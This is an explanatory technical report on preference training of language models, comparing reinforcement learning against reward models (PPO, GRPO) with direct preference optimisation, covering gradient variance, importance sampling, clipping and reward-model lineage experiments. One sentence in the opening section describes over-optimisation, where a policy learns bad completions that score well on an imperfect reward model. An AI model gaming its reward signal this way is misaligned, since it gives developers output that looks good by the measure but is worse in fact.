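# Reinforcement learning against a reward model compared with direct preference optimisation: data, variance and cost

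## How models are trained on preferences, with and without a reward model

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, after pretraining and instruction tuning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. In instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to questions and requests. In preference training, developers collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train the model to write more answers like the better ones.

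The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists three steps in training InstructGPT: instruction tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, training a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning (RL) on 31,000 prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced the last two steps with one that trains the model directly on the comparisons. Both methods start from the same kind of data and, in theory, aim for the same model. The choice between them therefore depends on practical differences in where the training answers come from, how noisy the training is, and what it costs.

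### Policies, completions and preference pairs

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. Given a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible *completion* (full answer) y. This is the product of the probabilities of the completion's tokens. It is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so the formulas below use logarithms.

A *preference pair* consists of two completions to one prompt, one marked as chosen (y⁺) and the other as rejected (y⁻). Besides pairs judged by people hired for the job, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists pairs that other language models wrote and judged, and pairs that researchers derived from up- and downvotes on public comments. The completions can come from any source, including the policy itself, an older version of it, or an unrelated model.

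### The reward model and the objective

A *reward model* takes a prompt and a completion and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each completion has a hidden score and that the probability of a judge preferring one completion over another depends only on the difference between the scores:

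P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over the pairs:

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The network behind r is usually a language model too. Developers often start from the instruction-tuned model that will also serve as the initial policy, and add a linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single score. The reward model and the policy then share a *lineage*, the chain of base model and fine-tuning stages from which a model descends. The loss does not require a shared lineage, so a developer can also download a reward model that someone else built on another base. Whether that works is one of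 the main questions in this report.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to the score of every completion to a given prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

With a reward model in hand, the policy's task is to write completions that score well without moving too far from where it began:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

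The expectation E is over prompts from a dataset and completions sampled from the policy. The *reference model* π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own completions, and the weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises it. If a completion is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the log-ratio is 2, and with β = 0.1 the penalty reduces the completion's reward by 0.2.

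Rafailov and colleagues point out that this *KL penalty* preserves variety in the policy's answers and stops the policy from leaving the region where the reward model is accurate. The second use matters more here because a reward model is a fitted approximation, and a policy trained hard enough to maximise its score can learn to produce bad completions that score well. Researchers call it *over-optimisation* when the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

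### One step of reinforcement learning

The expected reward is hard to maximise because the policy's parameters determine which completions are written, and a discrete choice of tokens has no derivative. RL algorithms get round this by sampling completions and using their scores to adjust the policy. Suppose the policy writes four completions to one prompt, and the reward model scores them 9, 11, 10 and 10. The simplest rule raises the probability of each completion in proportion to its score. Because all four scores are positive, this rule pushes up all four. The push they share cancels out over many samples, but in a single batch it is much larger than the differences of a point or two that distinguish better completions from worse ones.

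The remedy is to subtract from each score a *baseline*, an estimate of the policy's average score on this prompt. With a baseline of 10, the four scores become *advantages* of −1, +1, 0 and 0. The update makes the second completion more probable and the first less probable, while the other two don't affect the update (the next section covers the formula, called the policy gradient). The algorithm then discards the four completions, and the updated policy generates new ones.

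The two algorithms that matter most in this literature differ mainly in where the baseline comes from.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) learns it. A further network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, and training updates it alongside the policy. PPO also limits the size of each update. Writing completions is slow, so it pays to take several gradient steps on one batch, but after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the batch. PPO tracks this with the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, an action here being a token, and maximises

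min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage. With ε = 0.2, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, the formula goes flat and gives no reason to push it further; the mirror image holds for negative advantages. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same algorithm with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random, because on one task it went badly wrong. Those were small networks moving simulated limbs, a long way from language models, but the result explains why nearly everyone keeps some limit on the update.

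*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which removes PPO's value model. The paper argues that a value model needs a lot of memory and computation, because it is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train well, because it has to be accurate at every token while the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. GRPO samples a group of completions to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in that completion. For example, scores of 9, 11, 10 and 10 have a standard deviation of about 0.7, which gives advantages of about −1.4, +1.4, 0 and 0. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate term in the loss. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, each group had 64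 completions, β was 0.04, and the policy was updated once per round of sampling.

Both algorithms work with any source of scores. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers often use that program instead of a reward model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Results from that setting provide evidence about the noise and cost of RL, but little about whether reward models transfer.

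### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. For any reward r, the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times KL is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In words: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each completion by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The rescaling constant Z(x) is a sum over every possible completion, which nobody can compute, so the formula is no direct help in building π*. But it can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

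r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two completions to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference that contains two language models and no reward model. Putting the trainable policy π in the place of π* and asking, as before, that the recorded preferences be as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

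L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by β times the log-ratio, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, rewards written this way can represent any set of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can express.

For example, suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen completion and −3 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the chosen completion about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected one about a twentieth. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The implied probability that a judge prefers the chosen completion is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical,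 so both log-ratios are 0, the implied probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The implied probability has risen only from 0.5 to 0.62, despite the large changes in the policy's probabilities, because β shrinks every log-ratio tenfold.

The gradient also weights each pair by the probability that the policy still assigns to the wrong ordering. Here that weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.38. As the policy learns to order a pair correctly, that pair contributes less to the gradient.

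Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would have given the same margin and the same loss. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so training can widen the gap while both completions become less probable. In *Lecture 6*, a 2026 lecture on DPO, Lambert points to a training run of Olmo 1B, a small open model, as a case where the margin grows while the probability of the chosen completion can drift down. The lost probability must move to other completions, possibly ones that appear in no pair and that no judge has seen. In an RL loop, the policy would eventually generate such completions and the reward model would score them, whereas offline DPO has no step that does this.

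The shared objective guarantees only that the two methods have the same ideal solution if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data cover every completion that matters. With a finite set of pairs, RL relies on the reward model to extend the judgements to new completions, while DPO relies on the policy's own parameters to generalise from the completions in those pairs.

### Two requirements behind the phrase "on-policy"

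Much of the case for RL rests on its data being "on-policy", and writers use that phrase for two different things.

*On-policy data* are completions sampled from the current policy; completions from older versions or other models are *off-policy*. The distinction is a matter of degree, since PPO's later gradient steps on a batch are already slightly off-policy. Whether data are on-policy is also separate from the choice of loss. Basic DPO is *offline*, meaning that the completions are fixed in advance, but a developer can also refresh the pairs from time to time (*semi-online* training) or sample and label new ones at every step (*online* training). Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* names several DPO variants that do so. Rafailov and colleagues had already tried to limit the mismatch between the model and its data. Their standard recipe samples the pairs from the reference model, and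 where the pairs came from an unknown model, they first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen completions.

The other requirement is that the reward model accurately scores the completions the policy is currently generating. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) use "on-policy" in something like this sense in *RewardBench 2*, when they ask whether a reward model shares the policy's lineage and was trained on similar prompts. Training requires accurate scores, and shared lineage is a proxy that may make them more likely.

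Fresh completions and accurate judgements are separate requirements. A team that runs GRPO against another laboratory's reward model trains on fresh completions, but their scores may be poor. A team that has people carefully judge last year's completions has sound labels on stale data. Sampling more often fixes staleness but does not make the scores more accurate. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the old reward model may no longer suffice once the policy has changed. Its training loop therefore periodically builds new training data for the reward model from the policy's latest completions, mixes in 10% of older data and continues the reward model's training.

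Developers sometimes use "on-policy" more loosely, to describe a preference dataset in which the model to be tuned wrote only some of the completions and a pool of other models wrote the rest. Lambert reports this usage for the Tülu 3 data from the Allen Institute for AI. Under the stricter definition, such data are offline and mostly off-policy.

### Three quantities called "variance"

"Variance" causes similar trouble, because high variance is a defect in two of its senses and often an advantage in the other.

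*Gradient variance* is how much the estimated update direction changes depending on which completions are sampled. If the policy in the example above had written four other completions, the update direction would have been different. Baselines are used to reduce this variance. Offline DPO doesn't have this source of noise because its completions are fixed, but its gradient still depends on which pairs are in a batch.

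*Reward variance* is how widely a reward model's scores spread over the completions that one policy writes to one prompt. If all four completions score 10, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, however accurate the reward model may be on a benchmark. Malik and colleagues cite theoretical work by Razin and others which finds that reward variance, as well as accuracy, affects how well a reward model works in RL. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so even a tiny spread produces full-sized advantages, but this also magnifies the reward model's errors.

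*Run-to-run variance* is how much the final result changes when a team repeats the same recipe with another random seed. Developers have to repeat experiments to account for it. Noisy gradients may contribute to this variance, but the noise in single steps can also average out over thousands of updates, so the two have to be measured separately.

### Three claims to test

A reward model that ranks answers well in general may still be a poor guide for a particular policy. Malik and colleagues therefore conclude from their PPO experiments that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model rather than use the finished reward model. DPO avoids this mismatch in one sense, because it has no separate reward model, but its preference pairs may still come from a model other than the one being trained.

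Rafailov and colleagues gave an early argument that RL is noisier than DPO. Reward scores have no fixed zero, so shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount leaves the best policy unchanged. But without a baseline to absorb the shift, the policy gradient can have high variance and make learning unstable. PPO has to learn this baseline with a value model, which is itself hard to train, while DPO needs no baseline. The argument is sound, but it covers only gradient variance and predates GRPO's simpler baseline. Only repeated runs can show whether whole training runs vary more under RL.

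**RL needs more infrastructure.** Lambert writes that RL takes "a far larger infrastructure investment" than instruction tuning or DPO-like methods, but that it tends to be worth the effort. Ivison and colleagues list what DPO leaves out: reward model training, the slow generation of completions during training, and the value model. Of the three claims, this one looks the safest because it almost follows from the list of components. The size of the gap in memory, time and engineering work is an open question. It depends on which versions a developer compares, since GRPO has no value model and online DPO does generate completions during training.

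## Theory: why policy gradients need fresh samples and are noisy

An RL algorithm has to work out how a small change in the policy's parameters would change the expected reward. It can't score every possible completion, so it estimates this effect from a small sample of them. The formula behind the estimate, the *policy gradient*, explains why the completions should come from the current policy and why the estimate is noisy.

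### Deriving the policy gradient

Write θ for the policy's parameters. For one prompt, the expected reward is a sum over every possible completion:

J(θ) = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y)

Only π depends on θ, so the gradient of J, the direction in which J rises fastest, is Σ_y ∇π(y|x) · r(x, y). Sampling is no help with the sum in this form, because ∇π(y|x) is not a probability. But calculus gives the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π, which puts a probability back in front of each term:

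∇J = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) ], with y sampled from π

The sum is now an average over the policy's own completions. The algorithm samples a few, multiplies each score by ∇log π (the direction that makes that completion more probable) and averages the results. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average over repeated sampling, though any single estimate may be far off. Ronald Williams published this algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992. The KL penalty fits the same formula if the algorithm subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from each score.

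The log-probability of a completion is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so one score multiplies the gradient of every token. If a 500-token answer scores badly because of one wrong step, the update makes all 500 tokens less probable. The penalty concentrates on the bad step only over many samples, because the other tokens also appear in good answers.

A baseline b can come off the score without changing the average. Probabilities always sum to 1, so

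E[ b · ∇log π ] = b · Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = b · ∇1 = 0

and therefore

∇J = E[ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

for any b that does not depend on the sampled completion. The baseline affects only how widely the estimates scatter.

### An example with two answers

Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and can give only two answers to a prompt. It gives the better answer with probability σ(θ). At θ = 0 both answers have probability 0.5, and ∇log π is +0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the worse. The reward model scores the better answer 11 and the worse 10. The expected reward is therefore 10 + σ(θ), and its true gradient at θ = 0 is 0.25.

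Without a baseline, sampling the better answer gives an estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and sampling the worse one gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The mean is 0.25, which is the true gradient, but the standard deviation is 5.25, or 21 times the gradient. Half of single-sample updates move the policy toward the worse answer. Averaging 441 samples would reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient.

With a baseline of 10.5, the better answer gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the worse one gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The mean hasn't changed and the standard deviation is zero.

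The example also supports Rafailov and colleagues' point that scores have no natural zero. If the reward model had scored the answers 1 and 0 instead of 11 and 10, the preferences would be the same, but the standard deviation without a baseline would be 0.25 instead of 5.25. The gradient itself is proportional to the gap between the scores, so a reward model that barely separates the answers gives a weak signal and slow learning, even if it always ranks them correctly.

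In this small example, a constant baseline can remove all the noise, but that baseline need not be the average score. Once the policy gives the better answer 90% of the time, the average score is 10.9, but the baseline that removes the noise is 10.1. With a baseline of 10.9, the gradient of 0.09 has a standard deviation of 0.24. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the general formula for the best constant baseline, which is an average of the scores with each completion weighted by the squared norm of its ∇log π. They warn that the plain average may be far from the best choice, because long completions tend to have large gradients and length is often correlated with reward. In a real model, each completion's gradient also has its own direction across billions of parameters, so no single baseline can remove all the noise.

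### Baselines in practice

The policy's true average score on a prompt is unknown, so algorithms estimate it. The leave-one-out baseline for a completion is the average score of the other completions to the same prompt. If four completions score 9, 11, 10 and 10, the one that scored 9 has a baseline of 10.33 and an advantage of −1.33, the one that scored 11 has an advantage of +1.33, and the other two have advantages of 0. Because each baseline excludes the completion's own score, the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

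The group average does include the completion's own reward, which seems to break the rule. Han and Hu show that this only changes the scale of the advantages, which all shrink by the factor (G − 1)/G for a group of G completions. Here ±1.33 becomes ±1, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates. GRPO's further division by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much each prompt counts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that it favours prompts on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. One proposed variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division for that reason, but a hard prompt with a single correct answer then counts for less, and the policy may have most to learn from such prompts.

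A baseline averaged from a few scores is itself noisy. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that estimating the baseline from G completions multiplies the variance of the advantage, before any division, by 1 + 1/G. This adds 25% for a group of 4 and under 2% for a group of 64. The paper instead uses earlier rounds to keep a running estimate of the policy's success on each prompt.

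PPO's value model can change the baseline from token to token, which the other baselines cannot do. If it predicts a reward of 10 before a certain token and 7 after it, the drop of 3 indicates that this token was the mistake. These predictions are usually used through *generalised advantage estimation*, which adds up such changes over the following tokens and shrinks the later ones by powers of a number λ. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final score minus the prediction at the current token. That prediction then acts as an ordinary baseline and adds no bias. At λ = 0 the algorithm uses only the predicted change at the next token, which is much less noisy, but any error in the value model directly biases the gradient.

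### Completions from another policy

The derivation turned a sum into an average by relying on each completion turning up with probability π(y|x). If another model μ wrote the completions, the same calculation estimates

Σ_y μ(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)

which is not the gradient of the expected reward. It is the gradient of Σ_y μ(y|x) · r(x, y) · log π(y|x), an objective that rewards the policy for imitating μ's completions in proportion to their scores. The proof that a baseline does no harm also fails, because Σ_y μ(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) need not be zero.

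Suppose the batch in the two-answer example came from an older policy that gave the better answer 20% of the time, while the current policy gives it 50% of the time. Without a baseline, the average estimate is 0.2 × 5.5 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2.9. Training on it would make the better answer less probable, and collecting more data from the old policy would reduce the noise in the estimate but leave its sign wrong. Subtracting the old batch's average score of 10.2 corrects the sign, but the average estimate is then 0.16 instead of the 0.25 that fresh samples would give.

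The standard fix is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each term by the weight π(y|x)/μ(y|x). Completions that μ produces more often than π would then count for less, and those it produces less often count for more. The μ in the denominator cancels the μ in the sum, so the average is ∇J again, provided that μ gives some probability to every completion π could produce. In the example, the weights are 2.5 for the better answer and 0.625 for the worse. With the baseline still at 10.2, they bring the average back to 0.25, but the standard deviation rises from 0.12 to 0.38.

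The importance weights vary far more for a language model, because each weight is a product with one factor per token. If every token in a 200-token completion is 1.05 times as probable under the current policy as under the old one, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If the ratio is 0.95, the weight is about 1/29,000. A single completion with a very large weight can outweigh the rest of the batch combined.

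In real completions the ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, so 17,000 is an extreme case for so small a change per token. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the typical case. If the ratios at different tokens are independent and each has variance δ, the weight of an H-token completion has variance (1 + δ)^H − 1. If each ratio is 1.05 or 0.95 with equal chance, δ is 0.0025, and the standard deviation of the weight is 0.8 for 200 tokens, 12 for 2,000 tokens and more than 20,000 for 8,000 tokens, the longest response in the paper's experiments. The weights still average 1, so for long completions nearly all are close to zero and a very few are enormous. *VESPO* (2026) calls naive importance sampling impractical because of this exponential growth.

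### Weighting one token at a time

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token only by its own ratio. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that this corrects for the choice of each token but not for the text before it, which the old policy wrote and the current policy might rarely produce. The error grows with the total drift over the completion.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains why per-token weights are a sound approximation for nearly fresh completions but a poor one for stale ones. When each token's ratio is close to 1, the product of the ratios is roughly 1 plus the sum of their differences from 1, so an objective that adds up the token ratios has nearly the same gradient as the true objective. If each of 200 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, this approximation gives 1.20 and the product is 1.22. If each ratio is 1.05, the approximation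 gives 11 and the product is about 17,000.

Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, computed the bias and variance of these corrections exactly, using sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of four, which allows only 4,096 completions. At the largest drift between the two policies, and with a reward that depended only on the last token, the full correction was unbiased, but its estimated improvement had a mean squared error of 2.90. PPO's per-token weighting reduced that error to 0.30, but its expected gradient had a cosine of 0.20 with the true one (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), a bias that more data would not remove. A partial correction, which raised the ratio for the preceding text to the power 0.25, did better than PPO on both measures, with an error of 0.20 and a cosine of 0.53. The comparison left out clipping, which is meant to prevent such a large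 drift, so it shows what can go wrong without a limit rather than what normally happens in PPO.

Other proposals also fall between the two extremes. Zhang and colleagues multiply the ratios only up to the current token, since later tokens add noise to its weight without correcting anything. GSPO takes the geometric mean of all the ratios in a completion, which turns 17,000 back into 1.05. This keeps the weight numerically stable, but it is no longer the correction that follows from the derivation.

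Even fresh completions can be slightly off-policy. Most systems generate completions with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Zheng and colleagues note that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token with the same parameters, so a mismatch exists before the first update. Staleness adds to this mismatch when a system splits a large batch into several updates or lets generation run ahead of training.

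### How clipping trades variance for bias

PPO's clipping removes the incentive for large changes in a token's ratio only in the direction that the token's advantage favours. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient remains and can pull it back. Schulman and colleagues describe this objective as a pessimistic bound, because it excludes a change in the ratio only when that change would improve the objective.

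In the two-answer example, the policy's move from 20% to 50% has taken both ratios past the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, each in the desired direction, so both answers now contribute zero. The estimate is therefore always zero. It has no variance, but its bias is as large as the true value, 0.25. In a normal run, PPO would have slowed the policy well before this point, because samples of the better answer stop contributing when its probability reaches 24%, and samples of the worse answer stop contributing when the better answer's probability reaches 36%.

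| Who wrote the completions | Baseline | Correction | Average estimate (correct: 0.25) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | none | none | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Current policy | 10.5 | none | 0.25 | 0 |
| Older policy | none | none | −2.90 | 4.20 |
| Older policy | 10.2 | none | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Older policy | 10.2 | full importance weights | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Older policy | 10.2 | PPO's clipping | 0 | 0 |

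Under clipping, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before its gradient disappears, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that this can hold back rare but important reasoning steps. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) points out a further problem caused by the mismatch between the two programs. If the ratio uses the generating program's probabilities, some tokens can start outside the limits, and PPO then clips them before any learning has happened. Clipping also interferes with baselines, because adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update once the ratios are clipped, as Han and Hu show. Subtracting the group average cancels the constant, but with per-token weights the estimate generally stays biased, because the clipped gradients no longer average to zero at each token.

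Developers who reuse a batch accept the bias because training is less stable without clipping. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) separates two uses of the ratio, correcting for old samples and deciding what to clip, and finds that removing the clipping makes training significantly unstable. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) proves a bound on the bias that clipping and the dropped ratios introduce. With fully fresh completions and a single update per batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping doesn't limit the update. The remaining problem is the ordinary sampling noise that baselines address.

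### The gradient of DPO

Differentiating the DPO loss for one preference pair and reversing the sign gives the direction of the update:

β · σ( r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺) ) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

Here r̂ is the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), and the σ term is the probability that the policy assigns to the wrong ordering. Computing the gradient requires only running the policy and the reference model on two existing texts. This involves no sampling, so for a fixed pair and fixed parameters the gradient has no sampling noise. It needs no baseline, because a constant added to both rewards cancels, and no importance weights, because the loss is defined on the recorded pairs regardless of their source.

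In the two-answer example, with β = 0.1 and the policy still equal to the reference model, the update is 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.05 every time. Its standard deviation is therefore zero, even without a baseline. Its size is not comparable with the 0.25 above because the objectives differ.

DPO still has some randomness from which pairs land in each batch. Computing the gradient over the whole finite dataset would in principle remove it, whereas no finite set of samples gives an exact policy gradient for a language model. The choice of prompts and pairs also affects how much the policy can learn. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient has an upper limit, which depends on how much the preference probability varies across pairs of the policy's answers. The policy can therefore learn little from a prompt whose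 answers are all about equally good.

Label errors are more serious. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer an answer worth 11 to one worth 10 only 73% of the time. The other 27% of the time, the label is reversed and the update is −0.05. The average update is 0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.044, nearly twice the average. Unlike sampling noise, a wrong label stays the same from step to step, so DPO repeats the error each time it trains on the pair. These errors also affect RL, because the reward model is trained on the same labels and its scores reflect some of the errors.

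### The dispute over which method is noisier

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast PPO and GRPO, which use noisy estimates of the reward gradient, with DPO, whose objective "can be calculated from data without noise". That is correct for a fixed pair of completions. It is less true of the online DPO they also train, because the pairs depend on which new completions the policy samples.

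They add that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that a lower loss means a higher expected reward. Suppose a policy gives the chosen answer (reward 11) and the rejected answer (reward 10) with probability 0.45 each, and a third, useless answer (reward 0) that appears in no pair with probability 0.10. The expected reward is 9.45. Training that moves the probabilities to 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10 raises it to 9.72, while training that moves them to 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50 lowers it to 5.40. In both cases the chosen answer becomes four times as probable as the rejected one, so with β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The gradient is free of noise, but it is the gradient of a loss that has the same value for both policies.

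*Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)*, a blog post for the 2025 ICLR conference, argues the opposite about noise. It says DPO gives high-variance, unbiased estimates of how much each token contributed to the result, while PPO's value model lowers the variance but adds some bias. Its example is two solutions to a geometry problem that differ only in the volume they give, 600 or 500. Only a few characters matter, but the DPO label applies to the whole answer. In the post's experiment, training on this pair alone made both solutions less probable.

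The two claims are compatible because a DPO gradient can be repeatable and still assign credit to the wrong tokens. Lanchantin and colleagues' claim is about how much an update changes when the algorithm samples again, which for a fixed pair is not at all. The blog post's claim is about how well a limited set of whole-answer labels identifies the tokens responsible.

The blog post's argument also has limits. It estimates that accurate rewards would require a number of samples exponential in the length of the answer. That would hold if every possible answer had to be learned separately, but a neural network shares its parameters across answers and can generalise from one to another. In the geometry pair, the gradients of all the tokens before the first difference cancel exactly, because both solutions contain the same tokens in the same context. The benefit that the post claims for PPO comes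 from the value model. GRPO and leave-one-out methods give every token in a completion the same advantage, so they are no better than DPO in this respect.

The post supports its case with an experiment on LeetCode programming problems, with 1,200 prompts for training and 474 for testing. The starting model solved 21.2% of the test problems. With all the preference pairs, PPO raised this to 25.8% and DPO lowered it to 19.8%. PPO also scored higher with every smaller share of the data, though with 40% the gap was only 23.2% to 22.8%. The sampling error of each score is about 2 percentage points on 474 problems, so the largest gap is suggestive evidence that PPO did better, but the small gaps are not. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of token-level credit, because PPO also trained on fresh completions. It also doesn't measure variance in either sense, or how much the final scores would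 change with another random seed, since it gives a single score for each setting.

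## Experiments that pair a reward model with a different policy

A policy gradient with almost no noise can still make a model worse if the reward model's scores are poor. Training a reward model takes preference data and computing time, so many developers would rather download one. Public benchmarks rank more than a hundred of them by accuracy. Malik and colleagues built one such benchmark, RewardBench 2, and then ran the most direct test of whether highly ranked reward models also work well in RL, by training one policy with PPO against 17 different reward models.

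### Selecting completions and training on scores

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factuality, mathematics and safety. For most of them, the reward model scores one good completion and three bad ones, and gets a point only if the good one scores highest. Random scoring would get 25%. Most of the completions come from a pool of 20 language models, so the benchmark measures how well a reward model judges text from many sources.

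Malik and colleagues compared these benchmark scores with results from two uses of a reward model. The simpler use is *best-of-N selection*, in which a model writes N completions to a prompt and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest. The model's parameters never change. Tülu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made by instruction-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, wrote 16 completions to each prompt from seven standard tests, and 113 reward models each selected the completion they scored highest. The correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The researchers chose a fairly weak model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 completions right that it made little difference which one a reward model selected.

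The PPO experiments started from the same Tülu model and used prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data. The trained policies were judged by their average score on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version the Allen Institute trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
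| Tülu base, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu base, matching prompts, low benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tülu base, other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models, some of which the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Among the nine decent reward models that matched the policy, benchmark scores barely predicted how well the trained policy would perform. One reward model scored 49.8 on the benchmark and produced a policy that scored 60.2, while another scored 68.5 and produced a policy that scored 59.8. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of all 17, yet the policies trained against them scored only 0.4 to 2.3 points higher than the starting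 policy. A Tülu-based reward model with a benchmark score of 41.4 did as well in PPO as the best of those three. Three other reward model benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, were misleading in the same way.

### How much of the gap comes from lineage

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B SFT were both fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the "other lineage" in this experiment differs only in its fine-tuning. Two of the successful reward models started from a later version of Tülu that had already been trained with DPO and RL, so further fine-tuning within the policy's own lineage did no harm.

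Some of the runs differ only in the reward model's base. With the Tülu preference data, one epoch of reward model training and the same learning rate, Tülu-based reward models produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3, and a Llama-based one produced a policy that scored 56.4. When the Tülu data was combined with a second dataset, Skywork, the policies scored 60.4 with a Tülu base and 54.5 and 55.8 with a Llama base. Switching from a Tülu to a Llama base lowered scores by 3 to 6 points. Policies trained with reward models that had identical listed settings differed by 0.8 points in one case and 1.3 in another, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. If the base made no difference, the three Llama-based models would have a 1 in 220 chance of ranking last among the twelve decent ones (excluding the two trained on other prompts).

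That is decent evidence that these three reward models were bad for this policy, but much weaker evidence for a general rule about lineage, because the experiment covered one policy, at one size, and one base model outside the policy's lineage. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct might work badly in PPO with any policy. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against both kinds of reward model would show whether the order reverses, but Malik and colleagues did not include that experiment.

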